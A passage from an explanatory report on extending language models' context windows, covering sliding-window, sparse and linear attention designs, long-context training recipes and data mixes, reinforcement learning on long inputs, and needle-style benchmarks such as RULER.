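The simplest way to reduce that work is to let each token attend only to the last *w* tokens. With a window of 4,096, a million tokens need about 4 billion comparisons per head, down from 500 billion, and the layer's cache stops growing at 4,096 tokens. Information from further back can still reach a token, because a token 4,000 places back has itself drawn on the 4,096 before it. But that information has to pass through many intermediate tokens that also carry other information. Developers therefore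 usually combine sliding-window layers with some full-attention layers.

The Chinese company MiniMax tried this for its M2 model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares the full-attention model with a version that used sliding windows for part of its attention. MiniMax tested several such mixtures, training each on hundreds of billions to trillions of additional tokens.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
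| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (short exam questions) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several facts, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

Accuracy did not fall on short questions or at 32,000 tokens, so a developer who tested only those cases would have concluded that the saving did not reduce accuracy. After fine-tuning, results on tasks that require many steps were mixed. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, fell from 54.7 to 50.2, and the score on a simulated telecom help desk fell from 32.5 to 21.0. The score on a simulated retail help desk rose from 62.3 to 67.5.

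The loss may come partly from switching the model to sliding windows late in training. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, writes in the October 2025 post *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the attention heads retrieving distant information form early in pretraining, and that later training can hardly move that function elsewhere. A model trained with sliding windows from the beginning might lose less.

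### Learned sparse attention

Unlike a sliding window, which selects tokens by position, learned sparse attention selects them by content. A small component, the indexer, scores the earlier tokens for each query, and ordinary attention then runs over only the *k* highest-scoring tokens.

DeepSeek introduced its version in 2025 with DeepSeek-V3.2. The indexer has its own short queries and keys, separate from those of the main attention. For a query token *t* and an earlier position *s*, it computes

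$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{h} w_{t,h}\,\max\!\big(0,\;q^I_{t,h}\cdot k^I_s\big)$$

where *h* runs over the indexer's heads and *w* is a weight that depends on the query token. Suppose that there are two heads with weights 0.7 and 0.3. A position with dot products of 2 and −1 scores 0.7 × 2 + 0 = 1.4, one with 1 and 3 scores 1.6, and one with −2 and 1 scores 0.3. If *k* is 2, the main attention reads the first two positions and skips the third. No softmax is necessary here, because only the ranking matters, and the indexer can use very low numerical precision.

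The indexer needs its own training signal. A small change in its scores usually doesn't change which tokens it selects, so the error in predicting the next token can't be used to improve those scores. In MiniMax's design, the indexer learns to reproduce the weights that the main attention gives to the same tokens. Training begins with a short period of full attention, because an untrained indexer would select tokens at random.

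Sparse attention of this kind can miss evidence that the indexer ranks too low. It also remains quadratic, because the indexer still scores every earlier token for every query. Each score takes little compute, but at some length the scoring takes more compute than the attention it is meant to save. Ramirez and colleagues, who work for Subquadratic, a company that sells a rival design, put this point at about 52,000 tokens for DeepSeek's design.

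### DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next generation of models, which shorten the list that the indexer has to search. The models alternate between two types of attention layer. Compressed sparse attention uses learned weights to merge the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, and the indexer scores these entries. In the larger model, V4-Pro, attention then reads the 1,024 highest-scoring entries. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries without an indexer. Both types also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby text usually matters most and its exact wording is often needed.

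This makes the cache very small. A plain layer with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers stores 4,096 bytes per token. In V4, each compressed entry has 512 numbers, serves as both key and value, and mostly uses one byte per number. A layer with 4:1 compression therefore stores roughly 160 bytes per token, including the indexer's keys, and a layer with 128:1 compression stores about 5. The average is about 2% of what the plain layer stores, which agrees with DeepSeek's own figure for a million tokens. At 2%, the cache in the 80-layer example would take up less than 7 gigabytes.

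At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, and V3.2 already had sparse attention. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. The effect on accuracy is harder to determine. V4-Flash's base model outperforms V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's internal tests, but it also had better training data and other design changes. Only a version of V4 with full attention and the same training would isolate the effect of the compression.

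### MiniMax's sparse attention

MiniMax did run such a comparison for the sparse attention in its M3 model, released in June 2026. The design keeps all keys and values uncompressed and selects them in blocks of 128 tokens. A block's score is the highest score of any token in it, so one relevant sentence is enough to get the block selected. Each group of query heads selects its own 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token, so each group reads at most 2,048 tokens however long the input is.

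Lai and colleagues give the number of operations per layer as

$$F=\underbrace{H_{kv}\,d_{\text{idx}}\,N^2}_{\text{indexer}}+\underbrace{4\,H_q\,d\,N\cdot 2048}_{\text{attention}}$$

where *H*ₖᵥ is the number of key-value heads, *H*_q the number of query heads and *d*_idx the length of the indexer's vectors. Their model has 64 query heads and 4 key-value heads, and they report 28.4 times less attention computation at a million tokens. The formula reproduces this number if the indexer's vectors have 128 entries. It also shows that the indexer then accounts for 89% of the remaining computation. As the input grows, the saving approaches 32 times and can't exceed it.

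On Nvidia's H800 chips, prefill ran 14.2 times faster and decoding 7.6 times faster than with full attention. The speedups are smaller than the reduction in operations because selecting and gathering scattered blocks takes time. MiniMax reports more than 9 times faster prefill and more than 15 times faster decoding for M3 itself, but these figures compare M3 with the company's previous model rather than with a full-attention version of M3.

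To measure accuracy, Lai and colleagues trained models with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention, one used sparse attention from near the start, and one switched from full to sparse after 2.6 trillion tokens. The model that switched had extra training on long text for the tests at 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Full | Sparse from the start | Switched to sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
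| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 72.0 | – | 72.1 |
| HELMET, 128,000 tokens | 46.5 | – | 45.9 |

The model that used sparse attention from the start matched or beat the full-attention model on most tests, while the model that was switched to sparse attention lost a few points in mathematics and programming. At 128,000 tokens, the switched model's scores on individual tasks shifted slightly in ways the averages don't show. It was 2.2 points better at finding specific facts, but 1.4 points worse at counting frequent words, a task that depends on nearly all of the input, and 2.1 points worse at ranking and using retrieved documents.

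This is the best evidence so far that sparse attention can lose very little accuracy, but it stops at 128,000 tokens, where the formula gives a saving of about 16 times. At a million tokens, the same 2,048-token budget covers a share of the input one-eighth as large, and the indexer must rank eight times as many blocks. Lai and colleagues list "closing the residual long-context retrieval gap" as future work.

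### Other ways to select tokens

The design from Alibaba's Qwen team falls between DeepSeek's and MiniMax's. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the model's indexer averages its keys over groups of four tokens to shorten its search, but attention then reads the original keys and values of the selected tokens. The table compares what one layer of each design does for the last token of a million-token input.

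| Layer | Entries the indexer scores | Entries attention reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | none | 1,000,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4:1 | 250,000 | 1,024 compressed, 128 recent tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 128:1 | none | about 7,800 compressed, 128 recent tokens |
| MiniMax | 1,000,000 | up to 2,048 tokens |
| Qwen | 250,000 | up to 2,051 tokens |

DeepSeek's compression saves memory as well as computation but blends the details of neighboring tokens. MiniMax and Qwen keep every token's details, but their sparse layers need as much cache as full attention or slightly more.

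Subquadratic claims to have removed the remaining quadratic part with a design in which both the selection and the attention scale linearly with length. Ramirez and colleagues converted an existing open model to this design and report that one attention layer needs 8 times fewer operations than full attention at 128,000 tokens and 64.5 times fewer at a million. The saving doubles whenever the length doubles, as expected if each token reads a fixed number of others. On one chip, a layer took 0.97 seconds to process a million tokens, compared with 54 seconds for FlashAttention-2. Subquadratic reports a 575-fold saving at 4 million tokens for the newer version in its Savant model.

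The company has not published how the selection works. An indexer that scores every earlier token for every query is quadratic however small its vectors are, so a linear one has to skip most tokens without scoring them individually. It could, for example, sort tokens into groups in advance and search only a few groups, but it might then miss a relevant token in another group. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often this happens. The model retrieves single facts from very long texts almost perfectly, but Ramirez and colleagues do not compare it with the full-attention model they started from. Its training also included about a trillion further tokens of long text, according to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), so even that comparison could not separate the effects of the new attention from those of the new training.

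### Linear attention

Linear attention does away with the growing cache. In ordinary attention, the exponential ties each query to each key, so the model can't add up the keys and values before it knows the query. Linear attention replaces exp(*q* · *k*) with a product *φ*(*q*) · *φ*(*k*), where *φ* is some simple function of a vector. The sum can then be regrouped:

$$\text{output}_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}\big(\varphi(q_i)\cdot\varphi(k_j)\big)v_j}{\sum_{j\le i}\varphi(q_i)\cdot\varphi(k_j)}=\frac{S_i^{\top}\varphi(q_i)}{z_i\cdot\varphi(q_i)},\qquad S_i=\sum_{j\le i}\varphi(k_j)\,v_j^{\top},\quad z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\varphi(k_j)$$

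*S* is a table of *d* × *d* numbers and *z* is a list of *d* numbers. For each new token, the model adds one term to each and can then discard the token. The total work grows in proportion to length, while the memory stays the same size. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives the size of this memory as *d*² + *d* numbers per head, which is 16,512 when *d* = 128. With the same *d*, an ordinary head with its own keys and values stores 256 numbers per token, so its cache is larger after 65 tokens and about 15,500 times as large after a million.

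The drawback is that stored items interfere with each other. For example, suppose a memory uses keys of two numbers, with *φ* and the division omitted for simplicity. The model stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0), then 7 under (0, 1) and finally 2 under (0.6, 0.8). The memory is the sum of each key times its value, which is (6.2, 8.6). To read a value, the model takes the dot product of the memory and the key. All three answers are now wrong, as the third column of the table shows.

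| Key | Stored value | Plain sum returns | Delta rule returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 6.2 | 1.04 |
| (0, 1) | 7 | 8.6 | 1.72 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 10.6 | 2 |

The last column shows an improvement called the delta rule. Before storing a value, the model reads what the memory already returns for that key and adds only the difference. The memory returned 8.6 for the third key, so the model adds −6.6 times the key. The newest item is now exact, but the correction has damaged the two older ones. Gated DeltaNet, the version in recent Qwen models, combines this rule with a gate *α* between 0 and 1 that lets old content fade:

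$$S_t=\alpha_t\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t v_t^{\top}$$

Here *β* sets how strongly the new item overwrites the old content, and *I* is the identity matrix. Both *α* and *β* depend on the current token, so the model can learn to keep a name and let filler words fade. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refines the gate so that each channel of the memory fades at its own rate.

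State-space layers, of which Mamba is the best known, also update a state of fixed size, with *h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ for an input *x*, and compute the output from the state alone. The work on Mamba-2 showed that state-space layers and linear attention are, in suitable form, the same kind of operation, so they share a limit on recall.

### Why a fixed memory cannot recall everything

A counting argument proves that there is a limit. A memory of *n* numbers with *p* bits each can be in at most 2ⁿᵖ different states. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*ᵀ different texts of *T* tokens. If there are more texts than states, at least two texts must leave the memory in the same state. A model that has only this memory will then write the same continuation after both, so it can't copy both correctly. Exact copying of arbitrary text is therefore possible only up to

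$$T\le\frac{n\,p}{\log_2 V}$$

One head that keeps 16,512 numbers of 16 bits each can store an arbitrary sequence of at most about 15,500 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072. A hypothetical model with 36 layers of 32 such heads could store at most about 18 million tokens, so storage capacity alone doesn't rule out a million.

The practical limit is much lower because a model reads its memory by multiplying it with a query, not by decoding it perfectly. Read this way, a table with 128 rows can return the right answers for at most 128 arbitrary pairs of keys and values. Any further pair interferes with the others, as the third pair did in the two-row example. The model also has to select what to keep before it receives the question. If the question follows a million tokens of contracts, the detail needed to answer it may already be lost. Ordinary attention avoids this problem by keeping everything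 and searching it after the question arrives.

Ramirez and colleagues write that such models do well at summaries and classification, which need only a compressed version of the text, but poorly at exact reproduction and precise retrieval. *HydraHead* (2026) also lists long-range retrieval and exact copying as the weaknesses of pure linear attention.

### Hybrids

Most developers who use linear layers also add some full-attention layers. The linear layers carry a running summary of the text, while the full-attention layers keep the keys and values of every token, so the model can still look up an exact name or number. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, has three linear layers for each full-attention layer, so only a quarter of its layers need a cache that grows with the text.

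Recent hybrids differ mainly in their linear part. According to *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026), Kimi Linear and the newer Kimi K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, Qwen3-Next and the Qwen3.8 family use Gated DeltaNet, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 uses Mamba-2. HydraHead mixes full and linear attention within a layer, keeping full attention for the heads that retrieve distant information and converting the others to Gated DeltaNet.

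In *M²RNN* (2026), hybrid models that combined attention with a new kind of recurrent layer outperformed both a pure transformer and a purely recurrent model in perplexity and average accuracy on standard tests, though these measures can miss failures on long inputs. The paper attributes the gains to attention handling retrieval from the context, which frees the recurrent layers to do other work.

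Computation in the full-attention layers still grows with the square of the context length. If a quarter of the layers use full attention, total attention computation can fall by at most a factor of four at any length, and the cache is still a quarter of its former size. For the 80-layer example, that would be 82 gigabytes for a million tokens. Removing more full-attention layers would reduce both further but would eventually weaken retrieval.

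Qwen3.8-Flash-Next partly addresses this by combining both approaches. It has 36 layers of Gated DeltaNet and 12 layers of the sparse attention described above, so even the layers that can look up exact details read only about 2,000 tokens each. According to LMSYS, the indexer accounts for most of a sparse layer's compute once the context exceeds a few thousand tokens. The model is an early preview of the Qwen4 design, and LMSYS discusses its speed but not its accuracy.

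### MiniMax's changes of course

MiniMax has used linear, full and sparse attention in successive flagship models, and has explained its reasons more openly than most developers. Text-01 and M1, both from 2025, combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer with M2 in October 2025, then switched to sparse attention with M3 in June 2026.

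One of Sun's two main reasons for leaving the hybrid was a loss of accuracy that the usual tests did not measure. The hybrid looked as good as full attention on MMLU, on collections of reasoning and math problems, and on the long-input benchmark LongBench. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. MiniMax then built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but Sun did not know whether the test would still predict real performance in a larger model. Finding out would have taken a great deal of computation, which linear attention was supposed to save.

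The other reason was immature software. Linear attention should become more efficient than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but many versions spend their time moving data rather than computing. They are also more sensitive to low numerical precision, which had already caused serious problems in M1's training. Providers also save a lot of computation by reusing the stored cache when many requests begin with the same text, and linear attention did not yet support this well.

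M3's design avoids much of this second problem. Its main attention is still ordinary softmax attention over stored keys and values, so Lai and colleagues could reuse most existing software and convert trained models. MiniMax said it made the change to give AI agents longer context. M3 has a window of a million tokens, up from 192,000 in M2.

Sun's worry about hidden losses also applies to M3. MiniMax says sparse attention matched full attention on the vast majority of capabilities, but the detailed comparison relies mainly on standard benchmarks, much like those that had not revealed the earlier hybrid's weakness. One task in the results, RULER's variable tracing, requires following a chain of statements through 128,000 tokens, and the score there fell only from 97.8 to 96.8. That is encouraging, though the task is far simpler than the reasoning in which the hybrid failed.

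Other developers have not settled on one design either. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 publicly documented releases from 14 model families and found that attention designs were becoming more varied. Full attention with shared key-value heads remains common in recent models. Among the 11 leading open models compared, mechanisms that store tokens individually and look them up later kept a lasting role.

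## What training makes an extended window usable?

Rescaled positions let a model represent a distance of 500,000 tokens, and more efficient attention makes the computation practical, but the model still has to train on long text to learn to use tokens from that far back. Long text takes a lot of compute to process and is hard to find, since most documents are short.

### Training in stages

Developers do most of the pretraining on short sequences, continue on longer ones in steps, and then fine-tune the model to follow instructions. They leave long sequences until late because the computation needed for attention grows quadratically with sequence length, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains. Meta extended the context window of its largest Llama 3 model from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion training tokens. At each stage, training continued until the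 model's scores on short text had fully recovered and it retrieved every planted fact in needle-in-a-haystack tests up to that length.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a more recent example. The largest of the open K2-Horizon models has 375 billion parameters. The shares in the table exclude its final fine-tuning.

| Sequence length | Training tokens | Share | RoPE base |
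| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 15.1 trillion | 88.8% | 500,000 |
| 32,000 | 1.09 trillion | 6.4% | 1 million |
| 128,000 | 0.50 trillion | 3.0% | 10 million |
| 512,000 | 0.32 trillion | 1.9% | 10 million |

The later stages also taught the model reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, so the longer window accounts for only part of those 1.9 trillion tokens. A stage dedicated to extending the window can be much smaller. Nvidia used 33 billion tokens in such a stage for the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Sequences were a million tokens long in 92% of the training steps and 4,000 tokens long in the rest.

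Developers mix in short sequences to protect skills the model already has. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that training only on sequences of 512,000 tokens slightly lowered scores on short tests, and that mixing in sequences of 4,000 tokens improved both short and long results. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the chipmaker AMD first adapted its model to 64,000 tokens, then added a second stage with more mathematics, code and reasoning because those skills can decline during the first.

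A model can also lose its long-range ability in later training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia's 3.5 Super scored 79.9 on RULER at a million tokens, but only 33.5 after further training at 256,000 tokens. Another 9 billion tokens of long-context training raised the score to 81.0. A developer who tests long-context performance before the last stage of training may therefore publish a score that no longer applies.

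Training at 256,000 tokens helps a model that has not had a long-context stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a test on a version of Nvidia's smaller Lightning model that had been trained only on sequences of up to 8,000 tokens. After 100 billion tokens of training for agent work, this version scored within about five points of the regular long-context model on RULER at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but was 14 points behind at 256,000. With a long-context stage added, it beat the regular model at every length from 64,000 to 256,000.

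### Finding enough long text

A training stage with a 256,000-token window can consist mostly of short documents. In that stage of the open model ZGCM-1, only 31 billion of about 181 billion tokens came from texts longer than 64,000 tokens, according to *ZGCM-1* (2026). The developers included some of the short text to preserve ordinary skills, but long text is also scarce. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) found that documents of at least 64,000 tokens made up less than a tenth of the text in SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens, and that more than half of this long text was books.

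One remedy for a shortage of long documents is upsampling, or showing the model long documents more often than they occur in the data. Another is to join related files into one document. In SlimPajama, single code files that were long enough supplied only 2.8 billion tokens, but Gao and colleagues got 99 billion by joining all the files of each repository in a larger code collection. They did not sort the files by dependency, so related pieces of code could end up far apart.

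Developers also pack several documents into one sequence to avoid wasting space. Packing alone doesn't create useful long-range connections, because the documents are usually unrelated. Many developers therefore block attention between documents, and Gao and colleagues found that this improved results on both short and long text. This masking also saves computation, since sixteen documents of 8,000 tokens need only a sixteenth of the comparisons that one document of 128,000 needs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model whose training at 131,072 tokens, with this masking, took about as much computation as its predecessor's training at half that length.

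Nvidia trained a model with a target window of 128,000 tokens on sequences of 512,000 tokens, which had worked better in preliminary tests than sequences of 128,000 or 256,000. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) suggests that the longer sequences helped because fewer long documents were split when documents were packed into them.

Synthetic tasks make the model use the long text it is given. Apertus 1.5 was trained on long documents with inserted questions and checkable answers. For Nemotron Nano 2, Nvidia generated questions about academic documents of more than 32,000 tokens, and these made up 20% of the long-context data. Its successor, Nemotron 3 Nano, was also trained on a small amount of retrieval data meant to help with RULER-style tasks, so its RULER scores partly reflect practice on that kind of test. Nvidia left such retrieval data out of the training for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

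### How much long text, and which kind

In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that models mostly learn to use distant information during ordinary pretraining, and that a little long-text training is enough to extend this ability. They raised the RoPE base of Llama 2 7B and trained it on sequences of 80,000 tokens. After 500 million tokens of training, it retrieved needles fairly well within that length. After 5 billion, it also did so up to 128,000 tokens, but at 10 billion its results beyond 80,000 began to worsen.

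The mix of training documents affected retrieval even when it barely changed the loss. The model was poor at retrieval with SlimPajama's natural mix, but raising the share of long documents within each source from about 30% to 70% fixed this, with web pages, books and code each keeping their share of the total. Adding more books instead made the model better at predicting books and worse at predicting code, and adding more code had the opposite effect. On MMLU, whose questions are short, the model trained on the balanced mix scored 43.3, compared with 37.9 for LongLoRA, which extended the same base model using sparse attention and without upsampling long documents.

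Gao and colleagues then repeated the recipe on Llama 3 8B and gave the model harder tests. It found every needle but scored 23.1 at ranking search results, while Meta's long-context version, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 37.0. Training on a few billion tokens can thus enable retrieval without making the model good at harder tasks. The recipe also lowered the model's MMLU score from 66.5 to 63.1.

"How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)" looked for a better data mix by training the same base model many times, each time on 5 billion tokens at a length of 64,000, then fine-tuning each version and testing it on six kinds of task from the HELMET benchmark. Code repositories gave the best exact recall, while books were better for learning from examples and for summaries. An equal mix of the two had the highest average score. The best share of long text was 60%. Above that, short-text scores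 kept falling and long-text scores fell too, although perplexity on long books continued to improve.

The quality of the other 40% also affected both kinds of result. Every model in the table was trained on the same long data. The original model averaged 66.0 on short tests.

| Source of the short data | Long tests | Short tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SlimPajama | 52.9 | 64.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 53.0 | 63.0 |
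| DCLM-Baseline (filtered web pages) | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Selected mix of web, reference, math and instruction text | 54.6 | 65.5 |

The final model, ProLong, was trained on 20 billion tokens at a context length of 64,000 tokens and another 20 billion at 512,000. The 512,000-token stage took 5.5 times as many chip-hours for the same number of tokens. ProLong averaged 49.4 on HELMET at 128,000 tokens, compared with 46.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose long-context training used 20 times as many tokens. ProLong still did poorly on whole books. On NoCha, where models judge pairs of true and false claims about recent novels, it got 28% of the pairs right for the shortest books, compared with 25% for guessing.

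Gao and colleagues got their best results when the last step, fine-tuning on instructions, used only short conversations, which averaged 1,200 tokens. Replacing just 1% of them with synthetic long examples lowered the average score from 55.7 to 54.1, and replacing half lowered it to 43.3. This may not hold in general, because an 8B model wrote most of the synthetic examples and their model, ProLong, had already had a lot of long-context training. Nvidia, by contrast, fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Nano on sequences of 256,000 tokens (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025).

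### Why long distances stay undertrained

Even a training set made up entirely of long documents contains few long distances. In a sequence of *L* tokens, the number of pairs that are *i* tokens apart is

$$f(i)=L-i$$

A sequence of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair 2,047 tokens apart. Distances in the upper half of the range make up a quarter of all pairs, and those in the top quarter about 6%. Short documents make the imbalance worse. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that these shares drop below 20% and 5% with SlimPajama's natural document lengths.

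One study tested whether it matters how often a model sees a given distance between tokens in training. It trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens each, one with sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other with 4,096. It defined effective length as the longest input at which a model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer sequences reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. But when each model reached an effective length of 1,280, it had seen that distance about 100 billion times. How often a model had seen a distance seemed to matter more than the maximum length of its training sequences.

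This would also explain a result from ProLong's development. When Gao and colleagues continued training at 512,000 tokens instead of 64,000, the model did better on 64,000-token tests, with a ranking score of 32.9 rather than 28.0. Eight unbroken documents of 64,000 tokens contain 32,000 pairs of tokens that are 60,000 apart. One document of 512,000 tokens is the same amount of text but contains 452,000 such pairs, 14 times as many.

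An and colleagues proposed a remedy, called STRING, that needs no training. It replaces the rarely trained large distances with smaller ones when the model is in use. For a true distance *d*, the model uses

$$d'=\begin{cases}d & d<S\\ d-S+W & d\ge S\end{cases}$$

where *S* is a third of the window and *W* is 128. In a window of 120,000 tokens, a token 100,000 places back is treated as if it were 60,128 back, and the model never has to use a distance above about 80,000. The constant *W* keeps the nearest 128 tokens closer than anything that has been shifted. The price is some ambiguity, since a token 60,000 back now gets the same distance as one that really is 20,128 back.

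On RULER at 128,000 tokens, STRING raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 66.6 to 81.7 and Qwen2 72B's from 53.7 to 84.6. Evidently, these models could use much of the distant text once the distances were familiar. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, rising from 77.0 to 80.0, and its largest improvement was in variable tracing, from 70.4 to 88.1. On InfiniteBench, a set of nine long-input tasks, Llama 3.1 70B's average rose by 11.6 points, but about 8 of those points came from one task, looking up values in a long list.

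### Small design choices with large effects

The same training can work well on one model and badly on another. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, the comparison of 26 models described earlier, Bertsch and colleagues varied four design choices found in at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families: how the model normalizes its internal numbers, how many query heads share a key-value head, whether three of every four layers use a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, and whether pretraining sequences have 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Each model trained on 140 billion tokens before its context was extended.

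The table shows HELMET scores after the extension for six of the models, all of which use the same initialization scheme. "Olmo-style normalization" rescales queries and keys before comparing them, and normalizes each layer's output rather than its input.

| Design | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 design | 57.8 | 52.4 | 48.4 |
| Pretrained at 4,096 tokens | 58.5 | 50.2 | 42.1 |
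| 4 key-value heads instead of 8 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 43.5 |
| Olmo-style normalization | 58.2 | 48.5 | 39.6 |
| Sliding windows | 54.1 | 44.8 | 36.1 |
| Sliding windows, Olmo-style normalization, pretrained at 4,096 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 34.4 |

At 8,000 tokens, two of the changes look harmless or even slightly helpful. At 64,000 tokens, the same two cost 6 and 9 points.

The choices also interact. Sliding windows lowered scores by only 1.1 points in a model where every query head had its own keys and values, but by an average of 9 points in models where query heads shared them. The number of harmful choices in a model, out of the four, explained 67% of the variation in scores, more than any other single measure. Bertsch and colleagues attribute the worst results to combining several features that each limit what attention can express. The best model had 16 key-value heads and none of the other three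 features, and the worst scored 47% lower at 32,000 tokens.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because changing only the random starting weights moved long-text scores by about 8% of the full range on average, or roughly two points on HELMET. The large differences were more consistent. Two designs kept their order when one pretraining run of each continued to 2 trillion tokens, and three designs did so when the extension used YaRN in two stages. All the models had about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in much larger models is unknown.

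It is also unclear why rescaling queries and keys does harm. Models without it put more attention on the first tokens of the text, where a head can place weight that isn't needed elsewhere. Models that put more attention there tended to score higher, but this is a correlation, and it explains only 38% of the variation in scores.

Developers chose sliding windows and shared heads to reduce the computing resources a model needs to run, shorter sequences to speed up pretraining, and rescaled queries and keys to make training more stable. Short-text scores hardly reveal the damage these choices do to long-context performance, so it is worth trying a small context extension early in pretraining, before the design becomes too hard to change.

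### Reinforcement learning on long inputs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to long inputs, using 14,069 examples of up to 64,000 tokens. Some examples ask for a fact in different words from the text, so the model might have to connect a question about who enjoys fish with a sentence about salmon. Others require comparing facts from many documents, or solving a hard math problem whose numbers are scattered through an unrelated text.

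The model writes eight answers to each question. For most tasks, an answer's reward *r* is the share of the correct answer's words that it contains. Training then compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight answers are right (scoring 1) and six are wrong (scoring 0), each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Xu and colleagues therefore had a model try every question four times beforehand and kept only the questions with mixed results.

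They trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on seven benchmarks with inputs of up to 130,000 tokens.

| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.9 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 61.8 | 68.2 |

The gains varied by task and model size. The 30B model improved by 10.5 points on questions about financial reports but by less than 2 on GraphWalks, which requires following links through a long list. The 8B model got slightly worse on GraphWalks. In shorter training runs with the 4B model, training on the math problems alone helped more than training on retrieval or comparison tasks alone, and combining all three helped most. Adding a reward for coherent reasoning, as judged by another model, lowered the average score.

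The improvement carried over to inputs longer than those in training, but it shrank with length. On LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, the 4B model gained 8.6 points on documents of up to 64,000 tokens, 6.9 between 64,000 and 256,000, 4.6 between 256,000 and 512,000, and 2.1 above that. Input was capped at 230,000 tokens, so the model never received the longest documents in full. The results are therefore evidence of transfer only up to about three and a half times the training length.

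Nvidia relies on transfer across a much wider gap in length. Nemotron 3 Nano supports a million tokens, but the long inputs in its reinforcement learning had at most 32,000. Reinforcement learning on long inputs need not hurt performance on short tasks. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) rewarded a model for collecting the right evidence as it read, and found no clear loss on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

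Xu and colleagues also trained a 4B model that another team had already specialized for agent work. The share of tasks it solved within three attempts rose from 66.1% to 70.9% on GAIA, a set of research tasks, and from 27% to 34% on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web. They call this result preliminary because it comes from one model and two benchmarks.

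## How accurate are models on long inputs?

The best models of 2026 can find a single fact almost anywhere in a million tokens. They are less accurate when the answer depends on many connected parts of the text, and how much accuracy drops varies a lot between models and tests. Researchers have made harder tests as models mastered the old ones, so a score means little unless you know what the test required.

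### Finding one sentence

In a needle test, the tester hides a sentence such as "The best thing to do in Lisbon is to ride the number 28 tram" in a collection of essays, then asks at the end, "What is the best thing to do in Lisbon?" The tester repeats this with the sentence at different depths and in texts of different lengths, then plots the share of correct answers for each combination. By early 2024, leading models could generally pass with texts of up to 200,000 tokens.

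The database company Chroma describes the test as simple lexical retrieval, meaning that matching words is enough. Although a model that fails can do little else with a text of that length, one that passes may still be unable to summarize the text, compare two parts of it, or tell the right sentence from a similar one.

### RULER and BABILong

Eight of RULER's thirteen tasks are needle tests of varying difficulty. In a multi-key task, the text contains many sentences of the same form, such as "The magic number for Lisbon is 4821" and "The magic number for Oslo is 7309", and the model has to return the number for Oslo. Three other tasks are the variable-tracing task described in the first section and two word-counting tasks.

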